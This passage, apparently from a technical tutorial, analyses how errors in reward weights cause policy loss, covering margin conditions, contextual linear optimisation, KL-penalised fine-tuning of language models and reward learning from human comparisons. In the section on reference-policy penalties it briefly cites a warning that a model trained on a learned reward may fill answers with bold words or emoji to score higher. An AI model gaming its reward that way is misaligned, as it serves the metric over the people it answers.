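The regions do shrink when the corners lie close together along a curve. Suppose the robot can choose among n evenly spaced directions, so its polytope is a regular polygon with corners at distance 10 from the centre. Let the true weight vector have length 1 and point at one corner.

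| Number of corners | Largest free error in direction | Loss from choosing a neighbouring corner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 10 |
| 12 | 15° | 1.34 |
| 36 | 5° | 0.15 |
| 360 | 0.5° | 0.0015 |

With ten times as many corners, the largest weight error that causes no loss is a tenth as large, but the loss from just exceeding it falls to about a hundredth. Yang has a similar example, with corners along a parabola. Under the weights that make one corner best, a corner k places away is worse by k², so the loss is 1 for missing by one place and 100 for missing by ten.

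As the corners multiply, the polygon approaches a circle. No error in direction is then exactly free, but small ones are very cheap. Suppose that changing the weights by a small amount moves the best policy's feature expectations by at most K times that amount. Then μ̂ and μ* are at most K‖Δw‖ apart, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a loss of at most K‖Δw‖². The kink formula improves this by a factor of 2. The kinks are now tiny and spread along the whole path from ŵ to w*, so on average they are only half of ‖Δw‖ from the true weights:

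loss ≤ K‖Δw‖²/2

For the circle with radius 10 and weights of length about 1, K is about 10. An error of 0.101 then causes a loss of at most about 0.05. This matches the actual loss for the fork with a branch in every direction, where the standard bound was 2.02. Halving the error halves the standard bound but cuts the bound that uses K to a quarter.

The quadratic bound requires the boundary to be curved everywhere between the two weight vectors. A polytope can have thousands of short edges and still have one long, flat edge between two very different policies. If ŵ and w* lie on opposite sides of the hyperplane where those policies tie, K has no useful limit, and the loss is at least the edge's length times the perpendicular distance from w* to that hyperplane.

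## Average loss across many situations

Many agents face a slightly different problem each time they act, and few of these problems are close to a tie, where wrong weights are dangerous. Suppose the delivery robot carries parcels of varying fragility, so each delivery has a different true damage weight, spread evenly between 0 and 1.5. The robot estimates this weight from the parcel's label, and its estimate is always 0.1 too high.

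The best driving style changes at damage weights of 1/3 and 1, where two styles tie. The overestimate therefore causes a loss only when the true weight is less than 0.1 below one of these values, which happens in 13% of deliveries. The loss is small in these deliveries because the two styles are nearly tied. It is at most 0.6 near the first tie and 0.3 near the second, and averages half the maximum in each case. Over all deliveries, the average loss is 0.03. The width bound for a single delivery is 1, and the standard bound is 2.83.

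Halving the overestimate halves both the number of affected deliveries and the average loss in each of them, so the overall average falls to a quarter. For an overestimate of e, up to 1/3, the average loss is 3e². The loss also shrank with the square of the error when the achievable feature expectations filled a circle, which has a smooth boundary. Here the boundary has corners, and the average loss follows the same pattern because the parcels vary.

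### An example with an exact answer

Hu and colleagues study such problems under the name contextual linear optimisation. Before each decision, the agent observes a context, such as the weather and the time of day, and uses it to predict a list of coefficients, such as the travel time on each road. It then chooses, from a polytope of allowed decision vectors, the one that gives the best total of coefficients times decisions. The coefficients correspond to the weights, and the decision vector corresponds to the features. Each problem involves a single decision, so there is no discounting.

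In their simplest example the decision z is a number between −1 and 1, and the coefficient x is uniform on the same interval. They minimise a cost, but with the sign reversed the reward is xz. The best decision is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. An agent that estimates the coefficient as x − θ, for some small positive θ, decides wrongly only when x lies between 0 and θ. It then gets −x instead of x and loses 2x. Since x has density ½,

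average loss = ∫₀^θ 2x · ½ dx = θ²/2

With θ = 0.1, the agent is wrong 5% of the time and loses 0.1 on average when it is, so the average loss is 0.005.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied in each situation and then averaged, gives the general bound

average loss ≤ 2B × average length of the error

where B is the largest length of a decision vector. In the example B is 1, so the bound is 2θ = 0.2, forty times the actual loss.

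Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, find the exact constant for small errors in any polytope. Each tie between two neighbouring corners contributes

½ × (density of situations at the tie) × (distance between the two corners) × (component of the error across the tie)²

and the average loss is the sum of these contributions. (With several coefficients a tie is a whole surface, and the formula adds up the contributions along it.) In the example the density is ½, the corners −1 and 1 are 2 apart, and the error across the tie is θ, which gives θ²/2 again. An error that runs parallel to a tie contributes nothing there.

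The proof assumes that the density of the true coefficients has no jumps, and that the error is bounded and changes gradually from one situation to the next. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues checked the formula on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, with two million random coefficient vectors for each. The average loss grew as the error raised to a power between 1.980 and 2.016, and departed from the square as the errors grew. They also used the formula to decide where to improve the estimates. In a simulation of a battery that trades electricity at Californian prices, they generated more price scenarios where the uncertainty could change the battery's schedule. This cut the loss by 30.8% compared with spreading the same number of scenarios evenly.

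### The margin condition

The square comes from the even spread of situations around the tie. Other spreads give other powers, and Hu and colleagues describe them with a margin condition. Let Δ be the gap in a given situation between the best corner and the best corner that isn't optimal, which is the margin defined earlier for a single task. The condition is that, for some positive constant δ₀ and some α ≥ 0,

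P(0 < Δ ≤ δ) ≤ (δ/δ₀)^α for every δ > 0

The share of situations with a gap of at most δ shrinks at least as fast as δ to the power α. This share excludes exact ties, because either choice is right in a tie.

If no estimate is off by more than η, no decision's value is off by more than Bη. By the argument behind the factor of 2, the agent then loses at most 2Bη in any situation. A wrong choice loses at least Δ, so the agent can choose wrongly only where Δ is at most 2Bη. Multiplying the largest loss by the share of situations where a loss is possible gives

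average loss ≤ 2Bη × (2Bη/δ₀)^α

which is of order η^(1+α).

With α = 0, the condition allows any number of near-ties, and the bound is again the linear one. With α = 1, halving δ at least halves the limit on the share of situations within δ of a tie, and the loss is quadratic. Hu and colleagues show that the condition holds with α = 1 if the context has a bounded density and the coefficients depend linearly on it. If the gap is never below some fixed positive value, the condition holds for arbitrarily large α, and small enough errors cause no loss, as in the margin bound for one task.

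### Learning the coefficients from data

Agents usually estimate the coefficients from past observations. With n observations and a model of the right form, the estimation error is typically of order n^(−1/2). The linear bound then gives an average loss of the same order. Under the margin condition, Hu and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−(1+α)/2). With α = 1 this rate is 1/n, so halving the loss takes twice as much data instead of four times as much.

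In the simple example, if each observation of the coefficient has noise with standard deviation 1, the expected loss after n observations is exactly 1/(2n). This is 0.005 after 100 observations and 0.00005 after 10,000.

The result surprised Hu and colleagues because it favours estimate-then-optimise, which many researchers had considered naive. This method fits the coefficients as accurately as possible, regardless of how the agent will use them. The integrated alternative chooses the model whose decisions would have performed best on the past data. In simulations of the simple example, the loss fell as n^(−1.02) with the first method and n^(−0.669) with the second, close to the theoretical rates of n^(−1) and n^(−2/3). The integrated method uses less of the information in each observation because it scores models only by their decisions. If two values of θ lead to the same decisions on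 all the past data, they get the same score, even if one fits the observed coefficients much better.

Their larger experiment looks for the cheapest route across a 5 × 5 grid with 40 edges. The cost of each edge is a fifth-degree polynomial in five observed variables, plus noise. They compared estimate-then-optimise with an integrated method that uses an easier substitute for the true objective, for up to 1,000 observations and three kinds of model:

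- With the correct 31 polynomial terms, estimate-then-optimise did better.
- With only the five variables themselves, which can't represent the true costs, the integrated method did better, though its loss could still be large.
- With a flexible kernel model, which can approximate many shapes, estimate-then-optimise was again ahead and nearly matched its performance with the correct terms.

The second model loses the advantage because its errors don't shrink to zero, however much data it gets. The fast rate describes how the loss shrinks as the error vanishes, so if some of the error is permanent, some of the loss generally is too. In an experiment in *Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (2024), estimate-then-optimise with a misspecified model still lost 8.3% relative to the best decisions after 1,600 observations, down from 11.0% after 400. With a more badly misspecified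 model, it lost 10.4%, down from 12.4%.

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) reaches the similar theoretical conclusion that integration helps when the model is wrong, while the traditional method can be better when the model is nearly right. A designer who has left out an important feature has a wrong model. More data about the remaining features makes their weights more precise but doesn't remove the error caused by the omission.

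### Sequences of decisions

In a task with many steps, the states that the agent passes through can provide the variety. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to explain why agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. When two actions are nearly tied in value, choosing the wrong one loses little. The loss is at most of the order of the largest value error raised to a power of 1 or more, and the power is higher when near-ties are rarer.

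*Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Kallus and Uehara, 2021) uses this to derive how fast the loss shrinks for an agent that learns only from n recorded steps. The agent estimates the value of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. Here Δ is the gap in value between an optimal action and the best suboptimal one. The margin condition must hold for the states the agent would visit under any policy the method might return. If the value errors are of order n^(−1/2) in every state, the loss is again of order n^(−(1+α)/2).

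To guarantee such errors, they assume that the values are linear in known features and stay linear after each update of the learning algorithm, and that the recorded data cover every direction in feature space. In a simulated task that meets these assumptions, with γ = 0.9, the loss fell as n^(−0.96) for n between 64 and 512 recorded steps.

They expect α = 1 in most tasks with continuous states. With finitely many states there is always a smallest positive gap, so the loss eventually shrinks exponentially as the amount of data n grows. If that gap is tiny, the exponential decrease may not begin until n is very large. This result applies to each fixed task separately and doesn't give a common rate for all tasks with finitely many states.

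The same reasoning applies to wrong weights. They shift the optimal action values by at most ‖Δw‖B/(1−γ), and the policy π̂ is greedy for the shifted values. At each step it therefore loses at most twice this shift, and only in states where the gap is no larger than that. With α = 1, adding up the steps gives

loss ≤ 4‖Δw‖²B²/(δ₀(1−γ)³)

The error is now squared, but the bound has three factors of 1/(1−γ) instead of one. If B and δ₀ are both 1, it is tighter than the standard bound only when ‖Δw‖ is below 0.005 for γ = 0.9, or below 0.00005 for γ = 0.99. For long tasks, the quadratic bound mostly describes how the loss behaves once the weights are already very accurate.

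### Continuous actions and learned values

An agent that chooses a price or a steering angle has no gap between its best and second-best actions, since it can always find another action almost as good as the best. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, replace the gap with three quantities:

- The growth exponent p. An action at distance r from the best one is worse by at least g·rᵖ, where g can differ between states.
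- The smoothness exponent q, between 0 and 1. The value errors of two actions at distance r differ by at most Λ·r^q, where Λ is of order n^(−1/2).
- The margin exponent m. The share of states where g is below t is at most of order t^(1/m), so a small m means that few states have a flat peak.

If the greedy action is at distance r from the best one, it loses at least g·rᵖ. It also loses at most Λ·r^q, because otherwise the error couldn't have made it look best. Together these limit r, and with p = 2 and q = 1 the loss in that state is at most Λ²/g. Averaging over states gives a rate of

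n^(−min{p/(2(p−q)), (m+1)/(2m)})

apart from a logarithmic factor when the two exponents are equal. With p = 2, q = 1 and m = ½, the rate is 1/n. With q = 0, when nearby actions can have unrelated errors, it is only n^(−1/2). Wang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates without further assumptions.

They assume that the value errors are of order n^(−1/2) everywhere, and that no policy visits any group of states far more often than a fixed reference distribution does. They show that q is positive in models of stock control and service allocation if demand or incoming work varies smoothly, but it may not be if demand comes in fixed-size batches. Wrong weights are a favourable case, at least for a single decision, because they change the difference between two actions' scores by Δw·(φ(a) − φ(b)), so q = 1 whenever the features change smoothly with the action.

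*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) considers agents that use a neural network to estimate the value of each state. The agent uses a model to predict where each of its finitely many actions leads, and picks the action with the best predicted reward and next value. If these scores are off by at most Λ, the average loss from a single choice is of order Λ^(1+α), and an example shows that this power can't be improved. For the root mean square loss, the power is only 1 + α/2.

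This margin condition concerns the gaps between actions under the network's current learned values, which change during training. Many actions could be nearly tied at some stage of training even if their true values are well separated. Kolomeytsev shows that a condition on the true values is enough if the learned values stay close to them.

### Errors concentrated at the ties

A small average error doesn't guarantee a quadratic loss. In the example with x between −1 and 1, suppose the estimate is perfect except when x is within 0.447 of zero, where it is off by just enough to have the wrong sign. The average error is 0.1, the same as for a constant error of θ = 0.1, but the average loss is 0.2, which equals the general bound and is forty times the loss from the constant error. The fast rates therefore assume that the error is small in every situation, or at least very unlikely to be large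 in any of them. In this example, the average loss can't exceed 0.01 if no error exceeds 0.1.

Situations can also cluster near the ties. If a company uses a simple rule for the clear cases and passes only the close ones to the agent, x might be uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. A constant error of 0.1 then causes an average loss of 0.05, ten times as much as before. An average measured on ordinary cases would understate the agent's loss on these close ones.

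With only one situation, there is nothing to average over. If x is 0.09 and the estimate is off by 0.1, the agent loses 0.18 every time it faces that choice, close to the linear bound of 0.2. A designer who sets one vector of weights for one task may be in this position. If the designer's uncertainty about the true weights is spread smoothly across the ties, the expected loss may be quadratic in the error, but the actual loss can still be far larger.

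The problem also occurs in tasks with several steps. Kolomeytsev constructs a task with three steps and two actions in which the agent's only mistake is to predict one reward too high by η and another too low by η. These errors make the agent choose the worse of two options with similar values, and the resulting loss can be arbitrarily close to 2γη, however long the agent trains.

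## Policies held close to a reference policy

Developers of language models train them on an objective that subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model departs from a reference policy. The penalty makes the loss quadratic even when an agent faces the same close choice every time and so gets no help from variety among situations. Developers usually add the penalty because they distrust the learned reward. People can rate only a tiny fraction of possible answers, and Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) warn in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that a model trained on the learned reward alone may fill its answers with bold words or emoji to score higher.

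### The penalised objective

The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. Training on human feedback starts from there, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) explains. For a given prompt, the model chooses an answer with features φ. A whole answer counts as one action, so there is no discounting. The objective is

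J(π) = E_π[w·φ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(answer)/π_ref(answer))]

The KL divergence of a policy from the reference policy is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time. A policy that gives one of them 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.37, and one that always gives it has a divergence of log 2 = 0.69. A policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gives once in a million times has a divergence of 13.8. With β = 0.1, the penalty for that would be 1.38 units of reward.

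A linear reward is realistic here because developers often freeze a language model and train only a linear layer on its internal features, as Cho and Sun (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*. Their reward model has 2,048 weights and a constant.

### The best policy and the function F

For any weights w, let

F(w) = β log E[exp(w·φ/β)]

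with the expectation under the reference policy, and let π_w be the policy

π_w(answer) = π_ref(answer) × exp((w·φ − F(w))/β)

This policy makes high-reward answers more likely than they were under the reference policy, and F(w) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

w·φ = β log(π_w(answer)/π_ref(answer)) + F(w)

Substituting this into the objective gives, for every policy π,

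J(π) = F(w) − β KL(π‖π_w)

The divergence is zero only when π = π_w, so π_w is the only optimal policy and F(w) is its score.

Now suppose the developer trains on ŵ and gets π̂ = π_ŵ, with average features μ̂. Its score under ŵ is F(ŵ). Changing the weights to w* alters the reward but not the penalty, so its score becomes F(ŵ) + (w* − ŵ)·μ̂. The best possible score under w* is F(w*), and therefore

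penalised loss = F(w*) − F(ŵ) − (w* − ŵ)·μ̂

The gradient of F at ŵ is μ̂, so the penalised loss is the gap at w* between F and its tangent at ŵ. Without the penalty, the loss was the same kind of gap between V* and a linear function, but V* has kinks and F is smooth.

Differentiating F a second time gives the covariance matrix of the features under π_w, divided by β. In the direction of the weight error, the curvature is the variance of Δw·φ divided by β. By Taylor's theorem,

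penalised loss = Var(Δw·φ)/(2β)

where the variance is under π_w for some w on the line between ŵ and w*. Since Δw·φ is never larger than ‖Δw‖B in absolute value, its variance is at most ‖Δw‖²B², and

penalised loss ≤ ‖Δw‖²B²/(2β)

The linear bound also holds, because the penalty is the same under both sets of weights and cancels in the proof. For a single step, the linear bound is 2‖Δw‖B. With B = 1, β = 0.1 and ‖Δw‖ = 0.05, the squared bound is 0.0125 and the linear bound is 0.1. The two are equal when ‖Δw‖B = 4β, which is 0.4 here, and the linear bound is smaller for larger errors. Reducing β to 0.01 raises the squared bound to 0.125, which is above the linear bound. As β goes to zero, the squared bound grows without limit and F approaches V*, which has kinks.

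The constant ½ cannot be lowered. Suppose the only feature is 1 for a detailed answer and −1 for a brief one, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Then F(w) = β log cosh(w/β), where cosh x is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. If the true weight is 0.05 and the estimate is 0, the penalised loss with β = 0.1 is 0.0120, or 96% of the bound. Cho and Sun use the same function in a lower bound and note that it is quadratic near zero and nearly linear further out.

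### The robot with a penalty

We can treat the delivery robot's choice of driving style as a single action whose features are the style's feature expectations. In this example, the reference policy chooses all four styles equally often, and β = 1. The table shows how often the robot chooses each style.

| Style | True weights (1, 0.8) | Estimate (1, 1.1) | Estimate (1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3.8% | 0.4% | 52.1% |
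| Medium | 61.8% | 41.9% | 42.6% |
| Slow | 33.9% | 56.5% | 5.2% |
| Idle | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Penalised loss | 0 | 0.13 | 1.11 |

Without the penalty, the estimates made the robot switch completely to another style and lose 0.6 and 2.8. With the penalty, it shifts gradually between styles, but there are no longer any zero-loss regions. The estimate (1, 0.6) had zero loss before and now has a penalised loss of 0.11, because any error that changes the differences between the styles' scores also changes the probabilities.

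The general bounds are again very loose for the first estimate, at 9 for the squared bound and 8.49 for the linear one. The variance formula gives a much tighter result. Only the damage weight is wrong, and the variance of the damage total falls from 3.8 under the true weights to 2.5 under the estimate, so the penalised loss is between 0.11 and 0.17.

### Sharper analyses and their constants

Zhao and colleagues show that, when each answer is a single choice, the penalty reduces how much data a developer needs. By their key lemma, the penalised loss is at most 1/β times the average squared reward error, where the average is taken under the best policy for some mixture of the true and estimated rewards. The lemma also covers rewards that aren't linear. Their bound is twice the one from the tangent because the proof replaces a factor between 0 and 1 with 1.

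Turning this into a number of ratings requires assuming that rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R, that the true reward belongs to a known family, and that the developer can find the best policy for any reward in the family. The reference policy must also cover the answers well. The coverage constant D² limits how far the squared error on any one answer can exceed the average squared error under the reference policy. With d linear features, some reference policy achieves a D² of order d.

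Their method first collects ratings of the reference policy's answers and trains an intermediate policy on them. It then collects ratings of that policy's answers and fits the reward again to all the data. To reach a penalised loss of ε, the second stage needs a number of ratings of order 1/(βε), where earlier analyses of the same one-step problem required 1/ε². For β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, they prove that no method can need fewer than the order of the smaller of these two numbers. (All these figures also contain a logarithm of the size of the reward family.)

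The first stage must reduce the reward error to at most β on every answer the reference policy can give. The proof requires 128D²R²/β² ratings, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. With R = 1, D² = 10 and β = 0.1, that is 128,000 ratings before the logarithmic factor, so the theorem is more useful for understanding how the loss shrinks than for deciding how many ratings to collect.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, bound the penalised loss from both sides, as a step towards choosing which answers people should compare. For linear rewards their result is

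(m/(2β)) Var(Δw·φ) ≤ penalised loss ≤ (M/(2β)) Var(Δw·φ)

Here the variance is computed under the best policy for the true weights and averaged over prompts. The constants are m = μ/(4B²) and M = 4B²/μ, where μ is a lower limit on the features' variance in any direction, under any policy the developer considers. The lower bound means the loss can't shrink faster than the square of the error.

Han and colleagues assume that the model can represent the best policy, that its scores are bounded and smooth, and that every prompt has answers whose features differ in every direction that matters. If all the answers to a prompt had the same features, the weights would make no difference for that prompt. The constants in the upper and lower bounds differ widely. With p weights, the variances in p perpendicular directions add up to at most B², so μ is at most B²/p and M is at least 4p. For ten weights,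 the upper bound is therefore at least 1,600 times the lower one.

The proof also uses a formula for the curvature of the loss that is exact only at the true optimum. This doesn't change the result for linear rewards, because the tangent formula gives the same two bounds. The argument would need extra terms for neural networks whose scores aren't linear in their parameters.

### Many steps and weak penalties

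In a task with many steps, the penalty can apply at each step. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) starts from the multi-step form of the identity for J. In this form, the penalised loss is β times the expected discounted sum of the divergences between π̂ and the best policy, over the states that π̂ visits.

Applying the one-step bound in each state, with the largest shift in action values, ‖Δw‖B/(1−γ), in place of ‖Δw‖B, and adding up the results would give ‖Δw‖²B²/(2β(1−γ)³). This overcounts, because the value errors in successive states are related. Liu, who studies errors in the dynamics, avoids the overcounting by splitting the variance of a run's total into contributions from single steps, which can't all be large. The same idea applied to wrong weights removes one factor of 1/(1−γ):

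penalised loss ≤ (1+γ)‖Δw‖²B²/(2β(1−γ)²)

With γ = 0, this bound equals the one-step bound. With γ = 0.9, B = 1 and β = 0.1, it is smaller than the standard bound when the weight error is below 0.021.

Liu's agent knows the rewards and estimates the dynamics from N samples of each action in each state. Its loss shrinks as N^(−1/2) until the errors in its action values fall below about β, and as 1/N after that. Simulations of a small task with 1/(1−γ) = 40 showed both rates. So an agent with a weak penalty can still reach the faster rate, but it needs more data to do so.

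In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find a similar change for an agent that chooses among K options for T rounds and learns as it goes. If β is above √(K/T), the agent's total penalised loss grows roughly as (K/β) log² T. If β is smaller, the total grows roughly as √(KT), as it does without a penalty. For ten options and a million rounds, the change comes at a β of about 0.003.

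### What happens to the true reward

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that in many practical settings only the unpenalised part of the objective matters, and measures it separately. That part can change in proportion to the weight error.

Take the detailed and brief answers again, with β = 0.1 and a true weight of 0.1.

| Estimated weight | Change in average true reward | Penalised loss |
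|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.0299 | 0.0083 |
| 0.075 | −0.0126 | 0.0017 |
| 0.09 | −0.0045 | 0.0002 |
| 0.15 | +0.0144 | 0.0031 |

With an estimated weight of 0.09, the true reward falls by about twenty times the penalised loss. At the best policy for the true weights, a small change in behaviour alters the reward and the penalty by almost the same amount, so the two changes nearly cancel in the penalised objective, but the reward itself still changes. Overestimating the weight increases the true reward because the model moves further from the reference policy in the right direction.

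For small errors, the change in true reward is the covariance of w*·φ and Δw·φ, divided by β. It never exceeds ‖w*‖‖Δw‖B²/β. Behaviour no longer jumps, but it can still change quickly when β is small. For tasks with many steps, Xu shows that when the penalty rewards randomness, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference policy, the policy changes by at most 1/(2β(1−γ)) times the largest change in the reward. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a change of 0.01 in the reward could still move half of the probability in a state to other actions.

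The difference also appears when a model learns from n human judgements. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the penalised loss is at most of order 1/n, but its bound on the loss in true reward shrinks only as n^(−1/2). Ji and colleagues caution that an agent with a small total penalised loss may still do poorly when measured without the penalty.

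A strong penalty can also make the loss small by leaving little to gain from training. Estimating the weights as zero reproduces the reference policy, so the penalised loss without training is at most ‖w*‖²B²/(2β). Roughly, training helps only if the weight error is smaller than the true weights. Cho and Sun tested this on artificial data with β = 2, adding noise during reward learning to protect the privacy of the people who gave the feedback. On the penalised objective, 87% of the policies trained with 100 comparisons scored below the reference policy, as did 7% of those trained with 1,000.

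A developer who cares only about the true reward can still get a guarantee from the squared bound by adding the cost of the penalty. Let p be the probability that the reference policy gives the best answer. Always giving that answer would incur a penalty of β log(1/p), so the true reward of π̂ falls short of the best possible by at most

‖Δw‖²B²/(2β) + β log(1/p)

The first term shrinks as β increases while the second grows, and their total is smallest at β = ‖Δw‖B/√(2 log(1/p)). That total is ‖Δw‖B√(2 log(1/p)), which is again proportional to the weight error. If p is ½, the total is 1.18‖Δw‖B. This improves on the linear bound of 2‖Δw‖B because a policy that keeps some randomness never puts all its probability on the wrong answer. If the reference policy gives the best answer only 2% of the time, the total is 2.8‖Δw‖B, a weaker guarantee than with no penalty.

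## Weights estimated from human comparisons

The bounds so far take the weight error as given. When a developer estimates the weights from people's choices, the data determine how large the error is likely to be and which weights it affects. The estimates are accurate for features that often differed between the options, but may be far off for features that hardly varied. The ordinary length ‖Δw‖ counts errors in every direction equally, so a better bound scales each direction of the error by how well the data cover it.

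### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose a person chooses between two outcomes, and let x be the features of the first minus those of the second. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that the person prefers the first with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−w*·x))

The probability that a person prefers the first of two outcomes is ½ when the outcomes are equally good and approaches 1 as the first gets better. Slow driving is worth 0.6 less than medium driving, so people comparing whole runs of the delivery robot prefer medium to slow 65% of the time. Fast driving is worth 2.8 less than medium, so they prefer medium to fast 94% of the time.

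The developer then chooses the weights ŵ that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The choices determine the scale of the weights as well as their direction, because larger weights imply more consistent choices. Doubling the robot's true weights would raise the 65% to 77%.

A comparison gives information only about w·x, because changing the weights in a direction perpendicular to x leaves P the same. The amount of information is proportional to P(1−P), so one evenly balanced choice gives about as much information as 25 choices that people make the same way 99% of the time.

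### Measuring the error with the data

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the feature differences in n comparisons. Their covariance matrix is

Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)/n

Each diagonal entry of Σ is the average squared difference in one feature. The matrix defines two norms:

‖Δw‖_Σ = √(ΔwᵀΣΔw) and ‖x‖_Σ⁻¹ = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

The first is the root mean square of Δw·xᵢ, the error in the predicted value differences over the pairs that people compared. The second is large when x points in a direction that rarely varied in the data. For any Δw and x,

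|Δw·x| ≤ ‖Δw‖_Σ ‖x‖_Σ⁻¹

To prove this, choose axes along which Σ is diagonal, with entries s₁², …, sₖ². Then Δw·x is the sum of the products (sᵢΔwᵢ)(xᵢ/sᵢ), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by the length of the vector with entries sᵢΔwᵢ times the length of the vector with entries xᵢ/sᵢ. These lengths are the two norms. Applying the result to the line loss ≤ Δw·(μ̂ − μ*) from the proof of the standard bound gives

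loss ≤ ‖Δw‖_Σ ‖μ̂ − μ*‖_Σ⁻¹ ≤ 2‖Δw‖_Σ B_Σ/(1−γ)

where B_Σ is the largest value of ‖φ‖_Σ⁻¹ at any step. The product ‖Δw‖_Σ B_Σ has replaced ‖Δw‖B. Changing the units of a feature now has no effect, because Σ changes with them.

### A feature that rarely varies

Suppose people compare 10,000 pairs of short clips of the robot. In 9,900 pairs the clips differ only by one unit of speed, and in the other 100 they differ only by one unit of damage. Then Σ is diagonal with entries 0.99 and 0.01.

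| | Speed weight | Damage weight |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0.8 |
| Typical error of the estimate | 0.023 | 0.22 |
| ‖Δw‖_Σ if this weight alone is off by 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| ‖x‖_Σ⁻¹ for one unit of this feature | 1.0 | 10 |

The typical error in each weight depends on how much information each choice gives about it. An error of 0.3 would be extremely unusual in the speed weight, but not much larger than usual in the damage weight. Even with 10,000 comparisons, the robot chooses the wrong driving style about one time in five. If half the pairs had differed in damage instead, it would almost never choose the wrong one.

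For the estimate (1, 1.1), ‖Δw‖_Σ is 0.03 and the distance between slow and medium driving is 30.15 in the inverse norm. Their product is 0.905, just above the exact value of Δw·(μ̂ − μ*), 0.9. With ordinary lengths, the product was 1.27.

If a feature never varies in the data, Σ has no inverse and the data don't limit the error in that feature's weight. This is harmless if the feature is also the same under every policy. If the best policy gives that feature a different value, more comparisons of the same outcomes can't help, as *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) points out. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a related worst-case limit for every method that learns only from comparisons of a fixed policy's answers.

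### Accurate predictions, bad policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the fitted weights converge in the Σ norm. Suppose there are k weights, the true weight vector has length at most W, and the developer searches only among such vectors. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖Δw‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C√((k + log(1/δ))/(κ²n) + λW²)

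Here C is a fixed constant. Adding a small λ to every direction makes the matrix invertible but introduces the term λW². The constant κ is a lower limit on P(1−P), equal to 1/(2 + e^(2BW) + e^(−2BW)).

The proof shows that the likelihood falls away from its peak at a rate of at least κ in the Σ norm, so random variation in people's answers can shift the peak by at most an amount of order √(k/n)/κ. The guarantee weakens quickly when people's choices may be nearly certain. With B = 1, raising W from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons the guarantee requires by about five million.

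A small error in the Σ norm doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with four actions, here called A to D, and true weights of −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is zero for every action and is included only so the weights sum to zero.) People make n − 1 comparisons of A with B, but only one of B with C.

The comparisons of A with B determine the second weight accurately, but the first weight depends on a single comparison of B with C. B is worse than C by 1, so the person chooses B with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If the person chooses B, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit W allows. With a limit of 2, the estimate is about 1.36 instead of −1.

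The agent then chooses A, which is worth −0.9, over D, which is worth 0.1. This loss of 1 occurs about 27% of the time, however large n is. The theorem states a weaker bound, that the expected loss is at least 0.1.

The error of 2.36 in the first weight affects only one comparison out of n, so it adds 2.36/√n to the Σ norm. With 10,000 comparisons that is 0.024. The fitted reward predicts people's choices on the data almost perfectly, but maximizing it still leads to a bad action, because that action differs from the best one in the first feature, which the data barely cover. The example assumes that only one comparison involves this feature, however large n grows. If a fixed share of the comparisons involved it, its weight would converge too.

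### Pessimistic estimates

The remedy is to penalise policies whose value is uncertain. The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues has four steps:

1. Fit ŵ by maximum likelihood and calculate Σ.
2. Form the set of all weights w with ‖w − ŵ‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ f, where f is the limit from their convergence result. This set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, and it is longest in the directions that the data cover worst.
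3. Choose a reference vector v, and score each policy by its lowest value relative to v over the set, which is ŵ·(μ(π) − v) − f‖μ(π) − v‖, with the norm taken in the inverse of Σ + λI.
4. Follow the policy with the highest score.

The table applies this to the four actions when the single comparison of B with C is wrong. Here n = 10,000, f = 0.03, v = 0, λ is negligible, and the second weight is assumed to be exactly right.

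| Action | First two features | True reward | Fitted reward | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.54 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | −1.64 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The penalty for A and B stays at about 3 as n grows, because f shrinks as 1/√n while the inverse norm of their features grows as √n. The penalty for D shrinks to zero. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the loss of the pessimistic policy fell towards zero, while maximising the fitted reward kept giving a poor policy.

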